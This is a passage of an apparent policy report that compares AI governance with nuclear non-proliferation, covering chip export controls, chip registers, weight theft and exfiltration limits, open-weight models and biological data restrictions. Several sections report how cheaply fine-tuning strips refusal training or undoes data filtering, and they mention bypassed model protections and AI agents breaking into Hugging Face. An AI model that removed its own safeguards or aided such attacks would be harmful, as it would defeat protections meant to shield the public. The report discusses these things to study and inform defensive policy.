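AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this control is temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, which export bans strengthen. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making comparable chips. A delay of even a few years would matter a good deal in AI, though a treaty would presumably need to last longer.

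A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a big building and a lot of electricity. But from outside, the building looks like any other data centre. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of undeclared work in environmental samples, whereas training a model leaves no residue to collect. A run on 1,200 chips would draw less than 2 megawatts and could share a data centre with ordinary business customers.

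Legitimate demand for chips is also enormous. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and that no such line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, since some countries extract plutonium to use as reactor fuel, and the IAEA has an estimate of how long it would take to convert that fuel for use in a bomb. But they are right about AI. An inspector who finds 32,000 chips learns little about whether their owner is designing drugs or planning cyberattacks. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority for all dangerous nuclear work, but it is hard to imagine one for computing that so many businesses use. The controls would not affect most computers, however. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that the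 most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, while AI chips soon become outdated. Belfield therefore thinks countries could not escape an embargo by stockpiling chips, since they would have to keep buying new ones to compete. This is true at the frontier, but an old chip still performs as many operations as it did when new, and better algorithms let its owner do more with them, so a country content to stay a year behind the frontier could manage with year-old chips.

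Running a model also takes chips. If the owner of the 32,000 chips trained a model for 90 days and ran it for the rest of the year, running it would use three times as much computing as training did. A limit on training would not cover running models, including the large numbers of AI agents that worry the panels on AI safety. It also would not cover someone who copied another developer's weights and needed chips only to run them. A limit on the number of chips would cover both uses, but it would restrict many more legitimate businesses.

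Finally, AI chips, unlike plutonium, can be used over the internet. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without any of the hardware entering China.

### American export controls and their reversals

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but apparently could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

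In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control chips almost everywhere through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), but took another 18 months to replace it.

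In the meantime, the United States relaxed its controls on direct sales to China. Until January 2026, officials were to refuse licences for chips like the H200 by default. They then agreed to consider each application on its merits, under several conditions. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a given chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.

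This last condition protects an American lead but sets no fixed limit. If American customers bought a million of one chip, China could apply to buy 500,000, enough for more than a dozen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. A proportional limit would be an odd way to control plutonium, since half of the American stock would make a great many bombs. It makes more sense if the aim is to stay ahead in a commercial and military race, which is the reason stated in the rule.

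The rule of November 2026 covers the renting of chips in data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters must check who ultimately owns the data centre's customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can cover chips that a foreign data centre has already installed, if the centre later rents them to Chinese companies. The threshold applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

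The United States also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes an exception for American companies operating in those countries. The same rule formally cancelled the Biden framework and its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

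Officials now say that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call this claim "regulatory prestidigitation", because the 2023 rule never mentioned renting and the government had not enforced it that way. Companies find it hard to obey rules that change this often, and foreign governments may hesitate to base a lasting agreement on them.

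### Smuggling

Evidence on smuggling has become less favorable to chip controls. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that most assessments found fairly few chips were being diverted illegally. Nine months later, AI Frontiers cited reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China as a sign that even tight controls had not worked well.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that it made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, according to ETV Bharat's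 *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The suspicion remains unproven. Officials needed the seller's records to find out where the chips had gone, whereas an owner of plutonium under IAEA safeguards would have had to account for it all along.

### A register of chips

Belfield proposes a similar system of accounts for chips. Each advanced chip would have a unique number, and companies would report every sale and transfer to a register. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. If a chip disappeared, its last registered holder would be responsible.

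Accounting for chips would be easier than nuclear accounting in one way, because inspectors can count chips exactly. Suppose a data centre has registered 32,000 chips and secretly sent 750 of them elsewhere. If inspectors asked to see 130 chips chosen at random from the register, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This supports Belfield's view that random checks would probably be enough. But the operator could borrow chips from another site or install dummies, as the IAEA also watches for with nuclear material, so inspectors would need to check the chips' identities electronically.

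Inspectors might also be able to check where a chip is. Their computer would send the chip a coded request and time the response. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick response would show that the chip was nearby. Belfield says the response from a chip taken from Europe to China would be "a few microseconds" late. But a signal in an optical fibre travels only about 200 metres in a microsecond, so the delay would be tens of thousands of microseconds, which makes his method more practical than he suggests.

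Other checks would reveal more about how owners use their chips. An inspector could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that buyers could not combine them into a large cluster. They could also build chips that slow down or stop working without regular electronic approval. Foreign customers would probably dislike chips that need approval because another government would hold the keys, the same reason they had to avoid the Clipper chip in the 1990s.

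Governments have adopted only the simpler parts of this system. American exporters to China must have samples tested, and data centres that want American chips must investigate their customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Bills in the US Senate would make the Commerce Department track AI chips. Belfield proposed coded challenges and remote shut-offs, but he wanted pilot projects before anyone relied on such methods.

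### An atomic agency for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the UN secretary-general have all pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. In one of the more detailed plans, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor large training runs and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under a separate treaty, members would not sell large numbers of advanced chips to a country that failed to meet the standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts nuclear exports to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards.

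Belfield expects such an agency to grow slowly, as the IAEA did. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 but did not agree on its standard terms for full inspections until the early 1970s. By 2024 it was applying safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The comparison is less reassuring than Belfield intends, because an AI agency that took 13 years to begin full inspections might well begin them too late.

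An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would also have limited powers. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) stress that the IAEA cannot punish countries. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Companies would worry that inspections could expose trade secrets, which is why American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Belfield would limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips and racks, which might reveal little about the companies' models.

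AI Frontiers rejects the whole nuclear approach. It argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, an ingredient that others need and cannot make themselves. It also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that having even an old one changes how other countries treat that country, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. It proposes improving existing bodies instead, such as those that regulate medicines and aviation. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about behaviour. For example, they suggest that countries could warn one another before large training runs, much as American and Soviet ships gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres.

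The first objection goes too far, because for now nobody can train a leading model without very large numbers of chips that few companies can make. The point about degrees is harder to answer. The significant quantity works because it is tied to a clear outcome to prevent, the making of one bomb, and no single step in AI is equally clear. Governments do set limits on continuous scales, such as speed limits, but they would have to keep revising one for AI as algorithms improved.

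Chip controls may still be worth having as a way to gain time. Suppose they left a country with a tenth of its rival's chips. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the country could train a model equal to its rival's current one after about two years, assuming it learned of the same improvements. That is about as much extra time as Amodei wanted for safety research. AI Frontiers similarly argues that export controls give governments limited time and that governments must decide how to use it. If the leading country spent the two years racing further ahead, it would gain little safety.

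China is the largest obstacle to an agency. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together hold more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could check that its members' companies followed the rules, but it could not reassure the United States about China, the country it worries about most.

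Both superpowers supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Hatz, Boudreaux argues that they could agree on it only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. China has less reason to support a treaty on chips that would preserve an American lead. Belfield replies that his treaty would at least let China buy advanced chips if it accepted inspections. That offer was more attractive in 2024, when American policy was to refuse such sales. Since January 2026, Chinese companies have had a chance to buy some of those chips without admitting international inspectors.

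## AI models and data compared with nuclear material and nuclear secrets

A limit on chips affects who can train a powerful model. The trained model's weights are a file, and someone who obtains a copy needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it. Nuclear inspectors never had this problem with plutonium, which cannot be copied.

### Copying a model

If someone steals plutonium, the plant has less of it, and inspectors may notice the loss. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so taking inventory would not reveal the theft. The developer has to detect the copying from access logs or an unusual flow of data out of its network. This is one reason suspicions that China steals American weights are hard to confirm.

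The size of the file gives some protection against theft. The weights of a trillion-parameter model are a trillion numbers, which fill two terabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Developers often shrink the file by rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which makes the model cheaper to run, usually with a small loss of quality. The transfer times below assume a connection that runs at full speed and carries no other traffic.

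| Bits per number | Size of the file | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |

Any of these files would also fit on a portable drive from an ordinary shop.

Model weights are large files, so companies can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. At one megabit a second, copying two terabytes would take about six months. But companies have to move weights between data centres to serve their customers, so they cannot make every connection that slow. Anthropic began to limit the speed of outgoing data when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, and it required a second person's approval for some kinds of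 access. It did not claim that these measures would stop a foreign government that singled it out.

Governments have sometimes recovered fissile material, as when the United States and Russia took back highly enriched uranium they had supplied to research reactors abroad. An AI developer that finds its model's weights on someone else's computer can ask for them to be deleted, but it can't check that no other copies exist.

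### Secret from birth

An AI model is more like information about how to make a bomb than like nuclear material, because it can spread without its owner losing it. Vermeer points out that failures to protect nuclear secrets were irreversible, and that a determined research programme could reach the same results without stealing anything. He concludes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came to focus on physical things because information was so hard to contain.

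In the United States, most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing fissile material is secret as soon as it exists, and remains so until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The doctrine applies even to a private citizen who works the idea out alone, without ever having seen a classified document.

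The government tested the doctrine in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified sources, and a small left-wing magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print his article. In March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish. He accepted that the article would not let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, because that would take heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that autumn. No higher court ever decided whether the doctrine is compatible with the First Amendment.

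The judge's distinction between a design and a bomb explains why the leak did limited damage. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a fission bomb, and they produced a credible design in about three years. But a country with a good design still has to build or buy the plants that make fissile material such as plutonium, which takes years and is hard to hide.

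A model needs much less to make it work than a bomb design does. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter fits in the memory of one server with eight H100 chips. At $4 an hour per chip, that server costs $32 an hour to rent. Someone who copies the weights therefore has something much closer to a working machine than to a design for one.

Model weights are easier to guard than a nuclear secret in one respect, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers or reconstruct them from a description without repeating most of the training. Morland could explain the principle of the hydrogen bomb in a magazine, and other people could work it out for themselves. The algorithms, meaning the methods developers use to design and train a model, are more like nuclear design information. A researcher who changes jobs can explain a better training method in conversation, and a rival may discover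 it independently.

### How far open models lag behind

Many developers publish their models' weights, which limits what anyone can achieve by guarding similar ones. In 2026 the most capable open-weight models came from China, while the leading American models were closed, so customers could use them only through the developer's service or a partner's. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites two estimates of the gap by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May the centre judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. That month another Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

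If the gap is six to eight months, keeping a model's weights from a foreign company for two years achieves little after the first year, because by then the company can download a model about as good. AI Frontiers adds that if downloadable models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the most advanced models will not prevent most harmful uses.

Several months can still be valuable. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work, which gave them a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The estimates also compare released models on overall performance. A developer may have had its best model for months before releasing it, and an open model that matches it overall could still be much worse at the skill that worries a government.

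The gap also depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, in November 2026 without releasing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, made their new models less capable of carrying out cyberattacks. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

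### Export rules on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration included model weights in its worldwide rule on AI exports. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have required a licence. Officials would normally have refused one, except for exports to some friendly countries. The rule would also have covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips.

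The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing than the most powerful open one, so an open release could also free closed models from control. This made some sense, because it is pointless to forbid the export of a model that is worse than a free download. But the rule measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs used only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, although the resulting models were only months behind. Closed models trained with more operations would therefore have stayed under control even if these open models had already matched them.

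The treatment of published weights was also odd as a security measure, because a company would have needed permission to send weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them worldwide. Officials presumably wanted to protect open research, and a ban on publishing might have faced the same constitutional objection as the encryption rules of the 1990s.

Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* calls these the first controls on model weights. They never took practical effect, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply.

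A year later the administration found a more direct way to control models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could have access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get round the models' protections and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more protections, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the department had never before treated access to a model as an export.

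This amounted to a recall, and it worked within days because Anthropic's customers had never held the weights. A letter to Alibaba could not have recalled the versions of Qwen that people had already downloaded. The power to withdraw a model also worries foreign customers. President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would damage both the economies that depend on American AI and the American companies. Some customers may prefer open models for this reason.

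China proposed its own export control on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that met any of three criteria: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models over the parameter limit and none over the limit on operations. A company could stay under the parameter limit by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten criterion is very broad, since a model could meet it through efficiency or popularity alone.

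China's draft rule exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. It was still a draft on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). However, companies already have to register covered exports, and the form includes a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to the release of open weights. If China required a licence for each new release, the supply of strong open models could shrink quickly, and American controls on closed models would be more effective.

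### Protections that others can remove

A developer that publishes weights can first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But this training mostly hides what the model knows without erasing it, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which researchers call fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer, could consistently undo the existing protections.

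Oppenheimer hoped that denaturing nuclear fuel would make it hard to use in weapons, much as developers hope that training open models to refuse harmful requests will prevent misuse. To undo denaturing, a country would have needed a separation plant and probably a year or more, whereas removing a model's refusals takes rented chips and usually less than a day. Denatured uranium disappointed its supporters, but by that standard it was far better protected than an open model.

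### Filtering the training data

A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training documents for terms common in papers on dangerous biology, then used a small AI classifier to choose which documents with at least two of these terms to exclude. The two steps together took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training set.

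The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on this test and about as well on everything else. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier protections withstood.

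A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. An attack that used both fine-tuning and outside documents defeated every combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The models were also small and weak by 2025 standards, and multiple-choice questions on a related subject are only indirect evidence about weapons.

Measuring resistance in steps can also make it seem stronger than it is. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

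They tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. Biologists use these models to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish the weights. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left many viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution, but nobody had measured how long this protection would last as models grew.

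The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the proteins in a large database and others on the same database with various groups of viral proteins removed. They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The largest unfiltered model made much better predictions for viral proteins than the smallest. With the same increase in size, models trained without any viral proteins improved only about 36 per cent as much on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore worked better on larger models, on average. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

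Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost between $47 and $79. It used less than half a per cent of the model's training compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. The cost rose with the size of the model, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to deter a well-funded group.

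These results suggest that filtering protects best against people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model or cannot get the missing data. In this experiment, the missing data came from a public database.

### Restricting biological data

Data is in some ways the hardest input to control. Most training text is scattered across the internet, thousands of developers already have copies, and training does not use it up. Developers can also replace some of it with synthetic data, such as text written by another model or mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. If a government withheld one collection of ordinary text, a developer could probably manage without it.

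Of the data used to train AI, laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses come closest to being a scarce material, until someone publishes them. A model can produce any number of plausible sequences, but only an experiment can show whether a changed virus spreads more easily. Few laboratories can do this work, and very few people have new results at first.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on this narrow class. It would leave most biological data open and restrict mainly new data that link a virus's genes to properties such as how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity. Scientists would apply for access, as they already do for sensitive health records. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data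 Levels, with stricter controls at each step. Maiwald is a co-author, and his experiment supports the proposal because a filter lasts longer if the missing data are hard to find.

The strongest practical objection to data access controls is that they could slow the response to an epidemic. In early 2020 scientists everywhere needed data on the new coronavirus immediately, and *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed levels would have worked then. Officials could suspend the restrictions in an emergency, but they would have to do so within days, and some of the data they released would remain dangerous afterwards. The H5N1 dispute of 2012 showed how hard it is to share findings only with the foreign scientists who need them.

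There is also pressure to share more data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, complain that talk of dual use distracts from benefits such as new antibiotics. They want governments to support ambitious data collection, for example by sequencing the wild species on American public land. This is mostly compatible with the proposal, which would restrict data on hardly any of those species.

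China's draft rules would also use data as a control, by prohibiting the export of large models trained on the country's "core data" and offered as services, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Inspectors would find this difficult to enforce by examining the model alone, since the weights contain no list of the training data.

Someone must also decide which data are dangerous. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich warns against assuming that nuclear technology came with a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. Biologists should expect similar arguments over the boundaries between their data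 levels.

### The inputs side by side

The table compares the main inputs to AI with fissile material and nuclear design information. "Seen" means outsiders could detect the input without the owner's help, and "used up" means using it leaves less of it.

| Input | Counted? | Seen? | Withheld? | Recalled? | Used up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, chip by chip | Large data centres, but not what they are doing | For now, because few companies make the best chips | Rented access can end, but chips already sold are hard to recover | No, though chips become outdated |
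| Model weights | The file's size, but not the number of copies | No | Until someone steals or publishes them | Access to a closed model can end, but copies cannot be recovered | No |
| Algorithms | No | No | For a while, until staff move or rivals find them | No | No |
| Training data | Roughly | No | Rarely, except for new and costly measurements | No | No |
| Fissile material | Yes, within measurement error | Often, from the plants and the traces they leave | Yes, because making it takes large plants | Sometimes, if the holder cooperates | Yes, in a reactor or a bomb |
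| Nuclear design information | No | No | Partly, by law and secrecy | No | No |

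## When scientists' proposals are adopted and expert bodies work

Whether governments accept scientists' rules does not depend only on how easy a technology is to control. Uranium is much easier to control than a computer file, yet the physicists' plan for controlling it failed in 1946. The biologists' rules for altered bacteria, which copy themselves, became a condition of American research grants in 1976. The experts involved, the interests at stake and the available means of enforcement may explain more.

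### The eight cases side by side

Each row of the table gives ratings for the main proposal in one case. The ratings are rough, and "adopted" includes proposals that governments or companies accepted in an altered form.

| Case and main proposal | Did experts agree? | Size of community | Commercial stake | Military rivalry | Means of enforcement | Access to decision-makers | Adopted? | Kept? | Less danger? |
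|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb: international control (1946) | Its authors did | Small in 1939, large by 1945 | Low | Very high | None over Moscow | Close, then lost | By Washington, not by Moscow | Never in force | No |
| Recombinant DNA: a pause, then graded precautions | Mostly | Small | Low but growing | Low | Research grants | Close | Yes | Yes, as the rules loosened | Unclear |
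| Cryptography: voluntary review, then freer exports | Mostly | Small, then large | Low, then very high | High | Secrecy orders, export licences | Limited until business joined in | Yes | Mostly | Disputed |
| Nuclear tests: a monitored ban | Not at first | Small | None | Very high | Detection from afar | Close | In part in 1963, in full in 1996 | Mostly, but the 1996 treaty is not in force | Less fallout, but the arms race went on |
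| Bird flu: withholding details (2011) | Yes, then no | Small | Low | Low | Research grants, not used for this | Close, but only as advisers | No | Nothing to keep | No |
| Mirror life: not building it | Mostly | Small | Low | Low so far | US research funding | Growing | Yes, by would-be builders and US funders | So far | Too early to say |
| AI scientists: a pause (2023), then the ability to slow down (2026) | No | Large | Very high | High | None | A wide hearing, little power | No | Nothing to keep | No |
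| AI companies: safety frameworks and outside evaluators | In part | A few leading firms | Very high | High | Promises and a few laws | Very close | In part | Companies dropped some promises | Unclear |

The last column has only one clear success, the drop in radioactive fallout after 1963. A condition that helps scientists get their proposals adopted may therefore do little for safety.

### What helps a proposal succeed

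Disagreement among experts probably hurts their proposals more than agreement helps them. Cross argues that experts persuade outsiders better when they form a cohesive group, with shared professional standards and personal ties that help them settle their own disagreements first. But the US biosecurity board was unanimous when it advised journals to withhold details of the bird flu experiments, and the journals eventually published them. The Asilomar conference succeeded even though James Watson openly rejected its premise. All eight advisers who met in October 1949 opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them. He had other eminent physicists to listen to, and Haas noted that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue.

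A small community can coordinate easily, but any one member can wreck an agreement. Only a few laboratories were studying fission in 1939, so Joliot's refusal was enough to end Szilard's pact. Large numbers help more when scientists want to change a law than when they want to restrain their own research. Academic cryptographers criticised export controls for years, but the government relaxed the controls only after software companies, banks and privacy groups joined them.

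The cryptography case also shows that commercial interests do not always conflict with scientists' proposals, since the companies wanted the same thing as the researchers. In 1946, the plan for international control of atomic energy failed even though few people were making money from the technology. Military rivalry does not rule out success either. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the partial test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The bird flu board faced no comparable rivalry.

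The power to enforce rules helped a great deal in 1976, when NIH's control of grants made the biologists' rules binding. But NIH also funded both bird flu studies and did not use its grants to enforce the board's advice. Nor is enforcement always necessary, since the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria did so before any funder banned the work. Access to decision-makers is not always enough either. Few scientists have had better official access than Oppenheimer's committee had in 1949, and its advice was not followed.

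### Crises and uncertainty

Haas expects uncertain leaders to turn to experts. He described one view in which leaders then defer to whoever can give them credible technical advice, and another in which they defer only to advice that serves aims they already have.

The second view fits more of the cases. American officials let Oppenheimer shape their policy for a few weeks in 1946, but Truman then put a financier whom Congress trusted in charge of it. In 1959 new doubts about detecting underground explosions gave opponents of a test ban a reason to delay. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, President Trump chose a voluntary accord, which suited his existing dislike of slowing the industry. Uncertainty makes officials more willing to listen to scientists, but also to the scientists' opponents. The clearest exception to Haas's claim is the United States' vote against the UN's scientific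 panel on AI, since few subjects are more uncertain than AI.

Cross collects more specific conditions from later studies, and three of them can be checked against the eight cases.

- Kal Raustiala found that experts have more influence over the terms of a debate than over the final decision. This fits the atomic plan well, since the consultants supplied the idea of an international authority and politicians decided its fate.
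- Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith expected experts to do better where there are respected numbers and the problem concerns nature, not society. The test ban is a poor fit, because governments argued about the seismologists' numbers for decades.
- Andrew Jordan and John Greenway, like Sabatier, expected success when a proposal suits the norms of existing institutions. NIH already reviewed grants for scientific merit, so it could easily review them for safety too. The atomic plan asked governments to hand over their uranium mines.

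The third condition seems the most useful. It is weakest in the case of mirror life, where biologists gave up a goal that a major American funder had been supporting.

### Testing the mirror-life conditions

Governments have adopted scientists' proposals without each of the five conditions that the columnist in Mint drew from mirror life.

1. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable. At Asilomar most biologists thought they could contain it.
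2. No commercial capital had gone into the dangerous capability. Companies were already selling encryption when the government relaxed its export rules.
3. The community was small. The coalition for freer encryption was large.
4. No state had staked its competitive position on the technology. Both superpowers relied on nuclear weapons when they signed the partial test ban.
5. The pioneers gave up their own work. Edward Teller, a pioneer of the hydrogen bomb, campaigned against the test ban.

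The five conditions make more sense for voluntary restraint, which the biologists achieved, because a single determined laboratory or investor can restart the work if nobody can enforce a halt. Even so, the gene-splicing pause of 1974 held although the first condition was not met: Berg's group claimed only that the experiments might be dangerous.

The columnist does not think AI as a whole can follow the example of mirror life, but suggests that some narrow areas might, perhaps including AI that helps design organisms without supervision. Scientists might well agree that the harm from such a system would be uncontainable. Keeping commercial money out would be harder, because companies already sell AI tools for designing proteins and drugs.

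Proposals have tended to succeed when the people with the power to act lost little by acting, and this condition fits the cases better than any of the others. NIH kept funding gene splicing under the new rules. The American military kept testing underground after 1963. By 2000 export controls on encryption were costing American companies sales and achieving less and less. By contrast, under the atomic plan the United States would have given up its monopoly and the Soviet Union its chance of a bomb, and in a pause in AI the companies would have lost their position in the race.

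The bird flu case is also an exception to this condition. The US government would have lost little if the journals had left out the details, but nobody found a workable way to share them selectively. A proposal has to both be practical and require little sacrifice from the government. This explanation is easy to misuse, because outsiders often learn how much a government was willing to lose only after it has decided.

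### What expert bodies need

Once a government has set up an expert body, five things should help it to work:

1. a narrow question with a measurable answer,
2. its own data,
3. independence from its funders and from the people it oversees,
4. a decision that has to wait for its findings, and
5. a political master that wants the answer.

The US biosecurity board had almost none of these in 2011. It depended on papers that others sent it and had its office inside the agency that had funded the experiments. The seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts had a narrow question and plenty of data, but there was not yet a treaty to apply their answer to. They produced an excellent design that governments left unused for years.

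### The atomic agency in Iraq and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material to weapons, a narrower question than most expert bodies face, and it takes its own measurements. But it is not fully independent, because it answers partly to governments that it inspects. Wasil and colleagues explain that 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and that the member states elect the other 22.

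Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked the material that countries declared. They regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and found its declared material in order, while Iraq pursued a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to admit them to undeclared sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved an optional additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and look for traces of hidden work.

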